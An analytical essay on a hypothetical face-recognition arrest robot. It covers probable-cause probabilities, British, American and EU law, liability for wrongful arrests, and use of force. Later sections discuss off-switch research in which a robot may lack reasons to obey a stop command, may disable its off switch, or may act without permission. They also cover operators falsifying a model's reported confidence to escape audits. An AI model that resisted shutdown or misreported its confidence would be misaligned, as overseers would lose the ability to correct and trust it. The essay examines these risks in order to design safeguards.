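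The arrest robot could face this problem with identical twins. If one is wanted and the robot can't tell which it has seen, the chance of guilt is one half, higher than the one third for the men in the car. But the men in the car might all have been involved, whereas a twin's resemblance to his brother is no reason to think he took part in a crime. A court therefore might not allow police to arrest both twins, despite the higher probability.

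### A dog's alert and a robot's alert

The nearest precedent for a machine's alert is Florida v. Harris (2013), in which a police dog named Aldo signalled that he smelled drugs at the door handle of Clayton Harris's truck. The officer found none of the drugs Aldo was trained to detect, but found ingredients for making methamphetamine. Florida's highest court ruled that the alert could not establish probable cause without records of how often Aldo had been wrong on patrol, and the officer had kept records only of alerts that led to arrests.

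The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling. It considered controlled tests a better measure of a dog's reliability than its record on patrol, because the testers know where the drugs are. On patrol, nobody discovers the drugs a dog misses, and an alert to a car with no drugs in it may be a correct response to a lingering smell. If a genuine organisation has certified a dog after a controlled test, a court may presume that the dog's alert provides probable cause. The defendant can still challenge the test or the particular alert, for example by arguing that the handler cued the dog or that the conditions were unfamiliar.

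This reasoning would give great weight to an arrest robot's laboratory certificate. But the base rate may be much lower on the street than in the test. Suppose a dog alerts to 95 percent of cars with drugs and 5 percent of cars without them. Its alerts would be right 95 percent of the time if half the cars contained drugs, but only half the time if one car in 20 did. Goldberg, in *Getting Beyond Intuition in the Probable Cause Inquiry*, criticises the Court for relying on false-positive rates in this way.

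The Court's doubts about patrol records also apply less to face recognition. Officers may never learn whether an empty car smelled of drugs, but they can usually find out whether a passer-by is the wanted man. A court assessing the robot should therefore ask for its patrol record as well as its certificate.

### Reasonable grounds in Britain

In England and Wales, the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 lets an officer arrest someone without a warrant on reasonable grounds for suspecting them of an offence. Suspicion is a low standard. In Hussien v Chong Fook Kam (1970), judges described it as a state of conjecture in which proof is lacking.

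British courts have also allowed police to arrest several people even when some of them may be innocent. In Cumming v Chief Constable of Northumbria Police (2003), someone had apparently tampered with a CCTV tape, and police arrested the small group of staff who had the opportunity to do it. The Court of Appeal accepted that opportunity alone could provide reasonable grounds when only a few people could have committed the offence.

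However, two other requirements make the first premise less accurate in Britain. One is that the arresting officer must personally suspect the person. In O'Hara v Chief Constable of the Royal Ulster Constabulary (1996), the House of Lords held that an officer may rely on what others tell him, but that an order to make the arrest is not enough by itself. A robot that only says "arrest this man" would give an officer too little to base a suspicion on. If it reports that the man resembles someone wanted for a particular burglary, with a 4 percent chance of error, the officer can assess whether to suspect him.

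The officer must also reasonably believe that the arrest is necessary, for example to prevent an injury or to stop the suspect disappearing. Even if the suspect almost certainly committed the offence, an arrest may not be necessary if he has given his real name and agreed to an interview. American law is closer to the first premise. In *Pringle*, the Supreme Court cited its earlier ruling that an officer may arrest someone for committing even a very minor offence in front of him.

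### The numbers judges have in mind

In 1981, a researcher asked all US federal judges what percentage of certainty they attached to various legal standards. McCauliff (1982), in *Burdens of Proof*, reports these averages:

| Standard | Typical use | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | A brief stop by police | 29.59% |
| Probable cause | An arrest or a search | 44.52% |
| Preponderance of the evidence | Most civil cases | 55.33% |
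| Clear and convincing evidence | Some serious civil cases | 74.99% |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt | A criminal conviction | 90.28% |

The 166 judges who gave a figure for probable cause chose figures from 10 to 90 percent. Seventy-eight put it below 50 percent, 52 at 50 and 36 above. The judges gave "reasonable cause" a lower average, 40.73 percent, although the Supreme Court treats the two terms as equivalent. The survey is old and many judges did not reply, so it is weak evidence of what judges think now. But it shows that the same evidence could have been enough for one judge and far too little for another.

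Judge Danny Boggs of the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit later suggested that a much lower probability, a 5 to 10 percent chance of finding evidence, might be enough for a search, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Judge Boggs and Probable Cause*. TeachPrivacy, a blog on privacy law, called this ridiculously low. If police arrested people at that probability, at least nine in ten of those people would be innocent.

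The average alert at the invented station has a 64 percent chance of being right, which is above the judges' average threshold for probable cause, 44.52 percent. Yet under the earlier rule, which weighs the harm of a wrongful arrest against that of a missed one, the robot would let that person go. A threshold of 44.52 percent implies that a wrongful arrest is only 0.8 times as bad as a missed one (0.4452 ÷ 0.5548). Few people would defend that ratio, but probable cause is only a legal minimum, and a police force can set a higher threshold for its robots.

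### Whether courts should set a number

Goldberg wants courts to set a minimum probability for suspicion that comes mainly from a dog or a machine, including face recognition. Testers can measure how often a face matcher is wrong, whereas an officer who sees someone behaving oddly weighs many facts that are hard to quantify. But judges can't say whether the matcher's error rate is acceptable until they know what level of certainty the law requires.

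Goldberg's collection of dog cases shows how inconsistent the results can be.

| Court | The dog's record | Was the alert enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal appeals court, 2007 | Wrong in nearly half its alerts | Yes |
| Federal appeals court, 2010 | 55% right | Yes |
| Federal court in Ohio, 2002 | About 65% right | Not on its own |
| Massachusetts appeals court, 2008 | Five or six right, two wrong | No |

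Other facts may explain some of these differences, and seven or eight alerts are too few to show how reliable the Massachusetts dog was. Still, a police force could not tell from these decisions how accurate an arrest robot would have to be.

Other scholars want judges to see how often an officer's earlier claims of probable cause proved right. Police could compile this record more easily for a robot, which can store every alert, than for an officer who remembers mainly the successes. Researchers can also study past decisions on a large scale, as *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) did with more than 33,000 warrants.

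Kerr (2011) argues in *Why Courts Should Not Quantify Probable Cause* that expressing probable cause as a number would make judges less accurate. When police apply for a warrant, they describe the steps that produced evidence against the suspect. They usually leave out the steps that produced nothing, and always leave out the ones they never tried. A judge may sense that something is missing, but Kerr thinks a percentage would suppress that instinct.

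His example is an application to search a Harvard student's room for marijuana. The only evidence is a reliable study that found marijuana in 60 percent of the university's rooms. The judge doesn't know that an undercover investigation had linked half the rooms to drugs, and that this room was not one of them. Suppose 95 percent of the linked rooms contain marijuana. Then of every 100 rooms, 60 contain marijuana, and 47.5 of those are linked rooms. The remaining 12.5 are among the 50 unlinked rooms, so the chance for this room is 25 percent. Police had also failed to use a cheap, accurate marijuana detector at the door, perhaps because they expected it to find nothing.

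This is a good objection to trusting a number without knowing how police obtained it. A detective could submit a face match at 96 percent and leave out another camera view that scored far lower. But some of the missing information is easier to recover from a robot. If the robot logs every view, score and failed check, and police must show the judge the whole log, the judge can rely much less on instinct. Instinct can fail too, as it did when officers in Jacksonville dismissed Robert Dillon's alibi.

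Many judges dislike percentages. Some told McCauliff that they don't think in such terms, or that the same words mean different things in different cases. In an earlier survey that McCauliff cites, judges almost unanimously opposed using percentages at trial. The legal scholar Andrew Manuel Crespo proposes "probable cause pluralism", which could accommodate both sides by letting courts use statistics for some kinds of case and intuition for others. A minimum probability for machine identifications would fit this approach if courts treated it as necessary but not sufficient for an arrest.

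### Ninety-nine guilty people in a hundred

A thought experiment tests whether even a very high probability is enough. Of a hundred prisoners in a yard, ninety-nine attack a guard and one stands aside. Camera footage shows how many took part but is too blurred to identify them, and there is no other evidence. The probability that a prisoner picked at random is guilty is 99 percent.

Most people think a court should not convict him on this evidence, although 99 percent is well above the judges' average for a criminal conviction. In a related example, the gatecrasher paradox, most of the spectators at a rodeo climbed in without paying. If the organisers sue one spectator and their only evidence is the proportion who didn't pay, it seems wrong for them to win.

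Arresting the prisoners seems less objectionable than convicting them, because an arrest can lead to interviews, a search of their clothes and the release of the innocent man. The decision in *Pringle* suggests a court might allow it. But the puzzle still matters, because an arrest can put someone in jail for weeks, as it did Jalil Richardson.

Part of the discomfort may come from knowing for certain that one of the hundred is innocent. Colb, a legal scholar, points out that people accept a harm more readily when it is statistical than when it is concrete. They talk on the phone while driving, for example, but would not knowingly drive over a pedestrian's foot to reach a hospital sooner. A robot that made 100 arrests, each with a 99 percent chance of being right, would also wrongly arrest one person on average. That person would suffer as much as the innocent prisoner, even though nobody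 could have been certain in advance that there would be a wrongful arrest. Anyone who objects to arresting all the prisoners because one is innocent should be equally troubled by the robot's arrests.

### Causation and sensitivity

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson gave a different explanation in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986). She argued that evidence about an individual must have a suitable causal connection with what he did. If a witness saw a prisoner hit the guard and later describes it, the blow is a cause of that testimony. The proportion of guilty prisoners has no such connection with any particular man's conduct.

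One reply is that a guilty prisoner did help to cause the statistic, since without him the footage would have shown 98 attackers. Thomson's supporters would have to explain why this connection is not of the right kind. A causal connection also doesn't guarantee strong evidence. A witness who glimpsed the attacker in the dark may be right only 60 percent of the time, and it is not obvious why police should prefer his word to a 99 percent statistic.

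David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher proposed another test in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012). Evidence is sensitive if it would probably have been different had the person been innocent. A reliable witness probably wouldn't have accused a prisoner who stood aside, so the testimony is sensitive. The footage isn't sensitive, because if a prisoner who joined the attack had stood aside, it would still have implicated nearly everyone in the yard, including him.

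They argue that sensitivity matters because of incentives. If a court would punish a prisoner whether or not he joined the attack, the threat of punishment gives him no reason to stay out of it. Punishment based on sensitive evidence does give him a reason, because his choice affects whether he is punished.

This explains why the statistic is a poor basis for punishment, but it is less convincing for arrests, because police arrest people partly to find out what happened. The effect on incentives could also be tiny if such cases were rare. Whether evidence is sensitive depends on what would have happened otherwise, which can be hard to determine. Still, being detained is unpleasant enough that people have a strong interest in being able to avoid it by obeying the law.

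Kerr's account of missing information also offers a practical explanation. In real life, when police have only a statistic against someone, people wonder why police chose that person and why they found no other evidence. The thought experiment rules out those questions by assumption, but people may still react as though they were open.

### Evidence about a person or about look-alikes

Goldberg distinguishes statistics about a group, such as the crime rate in a neighbourhood, from the error rate of a tool used on an individual. She counts a face match as such a tool because it doesn't imply that everyone in a group is guilty.

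A match also does fairly well on the two philosophical tests when the robot checks a passer-by. His face causes the camera image, and if he is the wanted man, the same face caused the police photograph. If he were someone else, the robot would very probably not have flagged him, because it flags only one in 10,000 innocent people at the station.

A search of a huge gallery is different because police who pick one of the candidates may be relying on a statistic about look-alikes. If the software can't distinguish between the 41 candidates in the earlier example, each has about a 2 percent chance of being guilty. The software would have returned the innocent candidates whatever they were doing at the time of the crime.

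Most identification evidence, such as a witness's description or a DNA profile, comes from an individual, but its strength depends on how many other people would fit it. The robot's final probability likewise combines the face match with the prior odds. How much comes from each matters, because two alerts can have the same 4 percent chance of error for very different reasons.

| Where the robot sees the person | Prior odds that he is wanted | Likelihood ratio of the match | Chance of flagging an innocent person |
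|---|---|---|---|
| At the station | 1 to 5,000 | 120,000 | 1 in about 133,000 |
| Outside a flat where the wanted man lives with one other man | 1 to 1 | 24 | 1 in about 27 |

If the robot detects 90 percent of wanted people, the final odds are 24 to 1 in both cases. But the innocent flatmate has a one-in-27 chance of a false alert at each independent check because of where he lives, while an innocent traveller has almost no chance of one. Someone who thinks an arrest should depend on evidence about the individual therefore has good reason to treat the two alerts differently. They could require a minimum likelihood ratio as well as a maximum error probability.

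### What the robot's number is a probability of

The second premise requires the robot to state the probability that the person committed an offence, but its face matcher can at most estimate the probability that he is the person on the watchlist.

If a judge has already issued an arrest warrant, the officer may only have to establish the person's identity. In Hill v. California (1971), police had grounds to arrest a man named Hill and went to his flat, where they found another man, Miller. Miller showed them identification in his own name, but they arrested him. The US Supreme Court upheld the arrest because the officers had reasonably mistaken him for Hill. An accurate estimate of a 4 percent chance of error would probably satisfy this rule, although a court might ask why nobody made an easy further check.

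Even then, the probability of guilt could be low. If the judge issued the warrant on evidence that gave a 44.52 percent chance of guilt, and the robot reports a 96 percent chance that it has identified the man correctly, the chance that he is the offender is only about 43 percent. Without a warrant, the officer would also need evidence of guilt, which the robot's face matcher can't supply.

A hidden fault in the data can also make probabilities wrong in many cases at once. In *Introduction to Human–Robot Interaction and Procedural Issues in Criminal Justice*, Gless describes how Danish courts used telephone records to show where people had been. In 2019, it emerged that some telephone companies had changed how they processed the data without the police realising. The authorities ordered a review of more than 10,000 cases and released several prisoners. Most of the errors were human, so even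 reliable software would not have prevented them.

Gless also notes that criminal procedure traditionally begins with suspicion that a crime has occurred, whereas AI systems can now create that suspicion. A watchlist search follows the older pattern if detectives already have evidence against the man, but not if a face search alone put him on the list.

A robot's number could therefore justify an arrest only if independent evidence had already established probable cause against the wanted person, the number was an accurate probability that the robot had found that person, and no quick check was available. Otherwise, the number is only a reason to investigate.

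### American rules on face matches

Several American states and cities have rejected the argument's conclusion for face recognition, however high the probability. A Washington State law passed in 2020 bars police from using a face match as the sole basis for probable cause, though they may combine it with other evidence. Maryland has had a similar rule since October 2024 and requires the additional evidence to be independent. Virginia goes further and prohibits police from citing a match in an affidavit to establish probable cause for a warrant, but a defendant may use one to show innocence.

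Police can easily satisfy a rule against relying "solely" on a match by adding weak evidence, such as line-ups like those in Richardson's case. Detroit agreed to stricter rules in a 2024 settlement over the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams. Its police may not arrest people solely because of a face match, or because of a photo line-up that directly follows one, and they need independent evidence connecting the suspect with the crime before holding such a line-up.

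A 99.9 percent chance that a match is right leaves out failures the robot can't detect, such as a wrong photograph attached to a warrant. Independent evidence can reveal some of them, so these rules can be reasonable even when the reported probability is that high. The rules don't necessarily mean letting a dangerous person go, because police may be able to stop him briefly on reasonable suspicion while they check his identity.

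The rules were written mainly for investigations in which police use software to identify an unknown suspect. It is less clear how they would apply if a judge had already issued a warrant and the robot used a face match only to find the person. States that allow patrol robots should settle this explicitly.

### British rules and proposals

Britain has no statute specifically on police face recognition. Police rely on their general powers and on human-rights, equality and data-protection law. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live face recognition unlawfully, partly because its policies left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to deploy the cameras.

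No British statute rules out a face match as reasonable grounds for suspicion. National guidance treats a match as intelligence, and an officer has to decide what to do about it. Data-protection law also restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing, which would be an obstacle to a robot that detained people by itself. In December 2025, the government opened a consultation on a dedicated legal framework for face recognition. The government asked when police should be allowed to use the technology and proposed a new body to oversee it.

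A new law could adopt the "sole basis" rule from the American states. It would be more useful if it also defined independent evidence, since the police inspectors found that some investigators did not understand the need for corroboration.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act treats the arrest robot's main task as prohibited unless an exception applies. Since 2 February 2025, police in the EU may not use real-time remote biometric identification in public places except for three purposes:

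- searching for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack
- finding people suspected of certain serious crimes, such as murder, rape or armed robbery, that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

A member state must also pass its own law before its police can use these exceptions. A court or an independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. In an emergency, police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. A robot could therefore look for a suspected murderer if national law allowed it and a court agreed, but not for everyone who had missed a court date or stolen from a shop.

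Even when the search is lawful, police may not rely solely on the system's output to make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone. An arrest is such a decision, so the robot could not arrest someone on a face match alone, however small the probability of error.

Another part of the Act requires two competent people to verify an identification separately before anyone acts on it. But EU or national lawmakers who consider this rule disproportionate can exempt police, border, migration and asylum authorities from it. People flagged by an arrest robot could therefore lose this protection, while people identified by a private company's system would keep it.

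The two-person rule also does not apply yet. It is one of the duties for high-risk systems, which were due to take effect in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed those duties. For biometric identification systems, the new date is 2 December 2027.

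## Responsibility and human control when the robot has warned of error

Suppose the arrest robot flags a man at the station and reports a 4 percent chance that he is the wrong person. An officer in a control room approves the arrest, and the robot holds the man until a patrol arrives, but he turns out to be innocent. The robot's figure may still have been accurate, since one in 25 such identifications can be expected to be wrong, but someone must still be held responsible for his detention.

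### Four possible claims

No robot has made such an arrest, so the courts have not settled who would be liable. Under existing law, the man might blame any of four people or organisations.

The first is the officer. In England and Wales, the man could sue for false imprisonment, and the police would have to show that the arrest was lawful. He would normally sue the chief constable, who is liable for what officers do on duty. In the United States, the man could sue the officer personally, but officials have immunity unless they violated a clearly established right, which is hard to show when no earlier case involved a robot. A court might also find that relying on a 96 percent identification was a reasonable mistake.

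A claim against the force would concern institutional failures, such as poor training or giving officers too little time to check alerts. An American city is liable only if its own policy or custom caused the violation, so a written threshold could be important evidence.

If a police force lets officers approve 500 alerts a year, each with a 4 percent chance of error, and the officers catch none of the mistakes, it can expect about 20 wrongful arrests. An officer approving one alert sees only a one-in-25 risk, but the person who set the error threshold accepted all 20 arrests in advance. That person will usually work for the force or the manufacturer, so someone wrongly arrested may not be able to sue them separately, though an inquiry should still name them.

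A claim against the manufacturer would depend on whether the robot was defective. One wrongful arrest doesn't show a defect, because the robot had warned of the risk. But if the robot reported a 4 percent chance of error and 15 in 100 of those identifications were wrong, the warning was faulty. The manufacturer could also be liable if the robot's grip broke the arrested man's wrist, however accurate the reported chance of error was.

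All four might have acted reasonably, in which case the man would get nothing. A force that benefits from the 24 correct arrests could instead compensate the 25th person without anyone having to prove fault. Paying £5,000 for each mistaken arrest would add about £200 to the cost of every arrest.

### Whether the warning shifts the blame

The warning makes it fair to hold the officer responsible only if the officer could act on it. An officer who can see the man, ask for his identity card and refuse the arrest without being criticised for it has real control. An officer who sees only "4 percent" and has ten seconds to answer can't tell whether this alert is the one in 25 that is wrong, so that officer's approval records who approved the arrest but doesn't improve the decision.

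Juries may blame the officer too much anyway. *Human Psychology and Robot Evidence in the Courtroom* (2024) describes an experiment in which participants blamed an automated car less than its driver for an imaginary crash that killed a pedestrian after both had made errors. In another experiment, people rode in a simulated self-driving car during a crash that another driver caused. Those whose car had a name, a gender and a voice blamed it less than those in an otherwise identical car. Giving a police robot a friendly name could therefore affect how people judge its mistakes, although laboratory findings may not carry over to a courtroom.

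American courts give weight to an officer's judgement partly because they assume that police have specialised skills. *The Consequences of Automating and Deskilling the Police* argues that automation undermines this assumption. If the officer only approved a number, a court has little skill to defer to and should examine how the police force produced the number.

### A record that someone can challenge

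The man can contest the 4 percent only if the robot and the force kept what went into it.

| Record | What his lawyer could check |
|---|---|
| Camera images and police photograph | Whether they were clear, and whether an independent examiner sees the same person |
| Similarity score | Whether the robot used the right likelihood ratio for that score |
| Prior odds | Whether the assumed number of wanted people was realistic |
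| Threshold | Whether the robot followed the rule, and whether someone had recently changed it |
| Software version | Whether the published tests covered this version |
| Reviewer's decision | What the officer saw, how long the check took and what reason the officer gave |

Leaving out one item can make the rest nearly useless. Suppose the robot's 4 percent chance of error depends on the force's assumption that ten wanted people pass through the station each day, but the lawyer finds that usually only one does. The odds that the robot has the right man are then 2.4 to 1 instead of 24 to 1, so the chance of error is 29 percent. Nobody could have found this mistake if the force had kept only the final figure.

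These records also create a privacy problem because they contain pictures of innocent people. Deleting the pictures quickly would protect most of those people but could destroy the evidence that one of them needs. An outside body could hold a locked copy for a fixed period and release it only to the person concerned or a court.

### Machine output in court

Lawyers can't cross-examine a face-recognition system as they would a witness. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to the rules of US federal courts, gives the example of a witness who presents a face-recognition result but merely "pressed the button" and can't explain how the system works. Rule 702 already requires expert testimony to rest on sufficient data and on reliable methods, reliably applied, but it may not cover machine output that no expert presents.

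The committee therefore drafted a new Rule 707, which would apply the same tests to such output. Its May 2026 version would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, and would require notice to the other side. Civil-liberties groups and New York lawyers told the committee that courts already face this problem, especially in criminal cases. The Justice Department replied that existing rules are enough, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. The National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that other critics feared the rule would cover ordinary surveillance footage or require experts whom poorer parties couldn't afford.

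The proposal has since lost momentum. In October 2026, panels of experts struggled to distinguish "AI-generated" conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). Overley (2026) reports in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* that officials were moving towards shelving the project by November.

If the courts adopted Rule 707, it would apply at trial, but the federal rules of evidence mostly don't govern applications for arrest warrants. Jalil Richardson spent nearly three months in jail without a trial, and someone in his position needs the record within hours of the arrest.

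A complete record would let an expert test the match, as a partial substitute for cross-examination. The expert could run the same software version on the stored images, then replace the police photograph with pictures of known look-alikes. If several look-alikes scored as high as the wanted man, the match would be much weaker evidence than it first appeared.

### Mistakes that can't be undone

The earlier rule for weighing errors when detaining someone gives very different thresholds for different actions. In this invented example, missing the wanted person always counts as 1.

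| Action | Cost if this is the wrong person | Threshold for acting |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for identification | 0.05 | 5% |
| Hold the person until an officer arrives | 10 | 91% |
| Use force that could cause permanent injury | 1,000 | 99.9% |

When the robot asks the wrong man for identification, his answer can correct the mistake and he can walk on. But nothing the robot learns later can undo an injury. The robot should therefore take the steps that can be undone first and use what it learns from them before doing anything more serious.

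The last row also leaves out most of what matters in deciding whether to use force, because the probability covers only who the person is. A robot could report a 99.9 percent probability that a man is a wanted shoplifter, but if he were standing still with his hands up, there would be no reason to hurt him.

### Whether robots should use force on people

In *Hands up, Don't Shoot!*, Asaro (2016) opposes authorising automated systems to use violent or lethal force on people. He takes four conditions from United Nations standards for police: force must be necessary to prevent imminent death or grave injury, discriminating in its targets, proportionate, and accountable to the public.

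Machines can already aim a weapon with some accuracy, but recognising a threat is much harder. A person reaching into a pocket may be obeying an order to show identification. A gun may be a toy, and someone who ignores a spoken order may be deaf. Even experts can badly misread a movement. At the trial over the police beating of Rodney King in Los Angeles, they said that a movement of his ankle as he lay on the ground was a sign that he was about to fight back. Programmers would have to decide whose reading of such movements to build in. They would also have to choose a legal standard for using force, and Asaro argues that American rules permit force that international standards forbid.

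Better software could address part of this argument, since a robot might eventually tell toy guns from real ones more reliably than an officer can. But accuracy wouldn't settle who is responsible for a death or whether a machine should make such a decision at all.

The case for police robots is stronger when a person controls them remotely. In 2016, Dallas police used a robot carrying a bomb to kill a gunman. A commentary from the Future of Life Institute argues that liability was the same as if the operator had placed the bomb himself. The ACLU accepted that remote lethal force might be appropriate in extraordinary situations where lethal force is justified anyway. A commentary on the Duck of Minerva blog points out that an operator who is out of danger has no need to shoot first in self-defence and could use the robot to deliver something less harmful. *Policing Police Robots* adds that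 robots might make arrests safer for suspects as well as for officers.

Distance may have the opposite effect if officers find it easier to hurt a figure on a screen. The Policing Project, at New York University's law school, reports this concern and calls for a moratorium on robots that use force, including less-lethal force. Its reasons are that police have too little oversight and too much protection from liability, and that researchers know too little about how such robots affect people. It suggests that a task force could propose removing immunity when reckless or negligent use of such a robot injures someone.

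The group also proposes that police robots should not deliberately touch people without consent or block their way, except to keep them safe during a rescue or to keep them away from a hazard. Under this rule, the arrest robot could look for wanted people and call officers, but it couldn't hold anyone. This would remove the most serious risk and keep most of the robot's usefulness, at least where officers can arrive quickly.

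### When the robot becomes unsure midway

If a force does let a robot hold people, it has to plan for doubts that arise after contact. Suppose the robot takes hold of a man when the odds are 65 to 1 that he is the wanted person. His scarf slips, and what the robot sees of his lower face is 20 times more likely if he is someone else. The odds fall to 3.25 to 1, a probability of about 76 percent. Continuing to hold him requires as much justification as taking hold of him did, so the robot should let him go.

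Switching the robot off may not release the man safely. If the motors freeze with the gripper closed, he will still be held. If the power fails, a heavy arm may drop on him or a two-legged robot may fall over. A sudden release could make him fall if he is on a staircase, or endanger others nearby if he is armed.

According to *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024), one formal definition of safe shutdown requires that shutting down is never harmful. A robot gripping somebody's arm often can't meet that condition. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) instead defines the problem for particular circumstances, because different situations may call for different shutdown behaviour. For a robot that makes arrests, a developer could set a default shutdown behaviour for each stage of the arrest.

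| What the robot is doing | Default when it becomes unsure |
|---|---|
| Watching from a distance | Keep away and send the pictures to an officer |
| Standing in someone's path | Move aside |
| Holding someone | Stop pulling, loosen the grip gradually and call an officer |
| Holding someone beside a road or platform edge | Guide them away from the danger, then let go |

After releasing someone, the robot shouldn't hold them again without an officer's approval. Otherwise, it could grab and release the same person repeatedly if the probability kept crossing the threshold. A police force could avoid many of these problems by forbidding the robot to hold anyone unless an officer is close enough to take over.

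### The off-switch game

Officers also need to be able to stop the robot when it has no doubts of its own. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a robot would have a reason to let a person switch it off. In their model, the robot's goal is to do what is best for a human, but it is unsure how much the human would value a proposed action. Call that value U. The robot has three options:

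- act at once, which is worth U
- switch itself off, which is worth 0
- propose the action and wait, so that the human can either allow it or switch the robot off.

A rational human who knows U will allow the action if U is positive and stop it if U is negative. Waiting therefore keeps all the good outcomes and replaces the bad ones with 0.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells an example from Stuart Russell, one of the model's creators. A robot assistant is considering an expensive hotel for Alice, and its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If the robot asks first, Alice will agree 60 percent of the time, and the hotel will then be worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. Asking is still slightly better when the robot is fairly sure she will like the hotel. If the range is −10 to 90, booking at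 once is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5.

The result depends on the human's choice being informative. If a person pressed the switch at random, waiting would never be better than the robot's own best choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. When the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve, they show that

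incentive to wait = σ² × responsiveness − |μ| × chance of being overruled

Here μ is the robot's average estimate of U, and σ² is the variance, which measures the robot's uncertainty. Responsiveness is how steeply the human's chance of allowing the action rises with the action's value, averaged over the robot's beliefs. A robot that is very certain about U, or that has an erratic supervisor, has less reason to wait. But designers can't simply make the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be of little use.

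In the off-switch game, the robot is unsure what people want it to do, whereas the 4 percent is its doubt about whose face it sees. A robot could be certain who a man is and still not know whether the police want it to seize him in front of his children.

A robot whose error probabilities are perfectly calibrated may still have no reason to stop when told to. Suppose a developer programs a robot only to maximise arrests of wanted people. It would have reason to wait for an officer who knew the wanted man by sight. But it would have no reason to obey an officer who told it to stop because it was hurting the man, since his pain doesn't count towards its goal.

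### Objections to relying on the robot's incentives

Small communication errors can reverse the result. Neth points out that a robot may mishear a yes as a no. In the second hotel example, booking at once becomes the better choice if the robot mishears just over 1 percent of Alice's answers. Neth also argues that a robot may not value learning. For instance, if its designers make it especially cautious about worst cases, it may avoid information that could mislead it.

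The human may also know less than the robot. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that a robot can then do better by sometimes acting without permission, even if the human is perfectly rational. In one example, an assistant has to run code that deletes files. Only the human knows which version of the operating system is installed, and only the assistant knows which version the code was written for. Always waiting for approval is worth 1 on average, while immediately running code written for one version and asking about code written for the other is worth 1.75.

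Garber and colleagues also prove that if the human's information adds nothing to the robot's, the robot can do as well as possible without ever waiting. The officer who sees only "4 percent" is in that position. To give the robot a reason to wait, the force would have to give the officer other information, such as a view of the scene or access to the man's records. But Garber and colleagues found cases in which a better-informed human gave the robot less reason to wait.

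Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the robot could also disable its off switch, learn what people want from another source and then decide for itself. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that programming errors in the robot's model of human preferences can remove its incentive to obey. Carey recommends considering designs that need weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified module works correctly.

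The arrest robot's stop command should therefore work whatever the robot calculates. A separate controller could begin the gradual release described above as soon as an officer gives the command. The robot's uncertainty about what people want would still be useful, because it gives the robot a reason to ask before anyone has to stop it.

The person being held will probably tell the robot to stop too. "You've got the wrong man" is weak evidence of a mistake, because a wanted man might say the same. If he says "You're hurting my arm," the robot should loosen its grip, whoever he is.

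### Dishonest doubt

The robot's figures could be falsified as well as mistaken. An operator could make a robot report too little doubt so that more alerts pass the threshold for an arrest. The operator could also make it report too much doubt about people from one neighbourhood, who would then face more checks while the force claimed to be cautious. A manufacturer might exaggerate doubt so that every alert carries a warning and it can blame any wrongful arrest on an officer who ignored one.

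*Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) showed that a system's owner can lower its confidence about a chosen group without making its answers less accurate. In one test, the researchers took a network that estimated people's ages from photographs and lowered its confidence only for white men. Its accuracy stayed at about 57 percent, so an audit of accuracy would not have detected the change, but its expected calibration error rose from 0.067 to 0.173.

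An outside auditor can detect this by checking the robot's calibration. Suppose the robot reports a 4 percent chance of error for each of 200 alerts, and the auditor establishes the true identities behind them. About eight alerts should be wrong. If only one is, the robot is probably overstating its chance of error, since a true error rate of 4 percent would produce so few errors in only about three of 1,000 such audits. If the robot had reported 1 percent and ten alerts were wrong, it would almost certainly be understating its chance of error.

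The owner might give the auditor figures from a different, honest version of the software. To prevent this, Rabanser and colleagues use a cryptographic proof, which shows that the figures come from the model the owner committed to, without revealing how that model works. The proof takes less than a second per case for small models, but they report 333 seconds per photograph for the age-estimating network, so checking 1,000 photographs would take nearly four days.

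Poor calibration can be an honest mistake, so a bad audit result is a reason to investigate, not proof of fraud. The auditor also needs enough test cases from the people affected. If the operator has exaggerated the robot's doubt only about young men from one estate, and the test pictures include none of them, the audit will miss the exaggeration.
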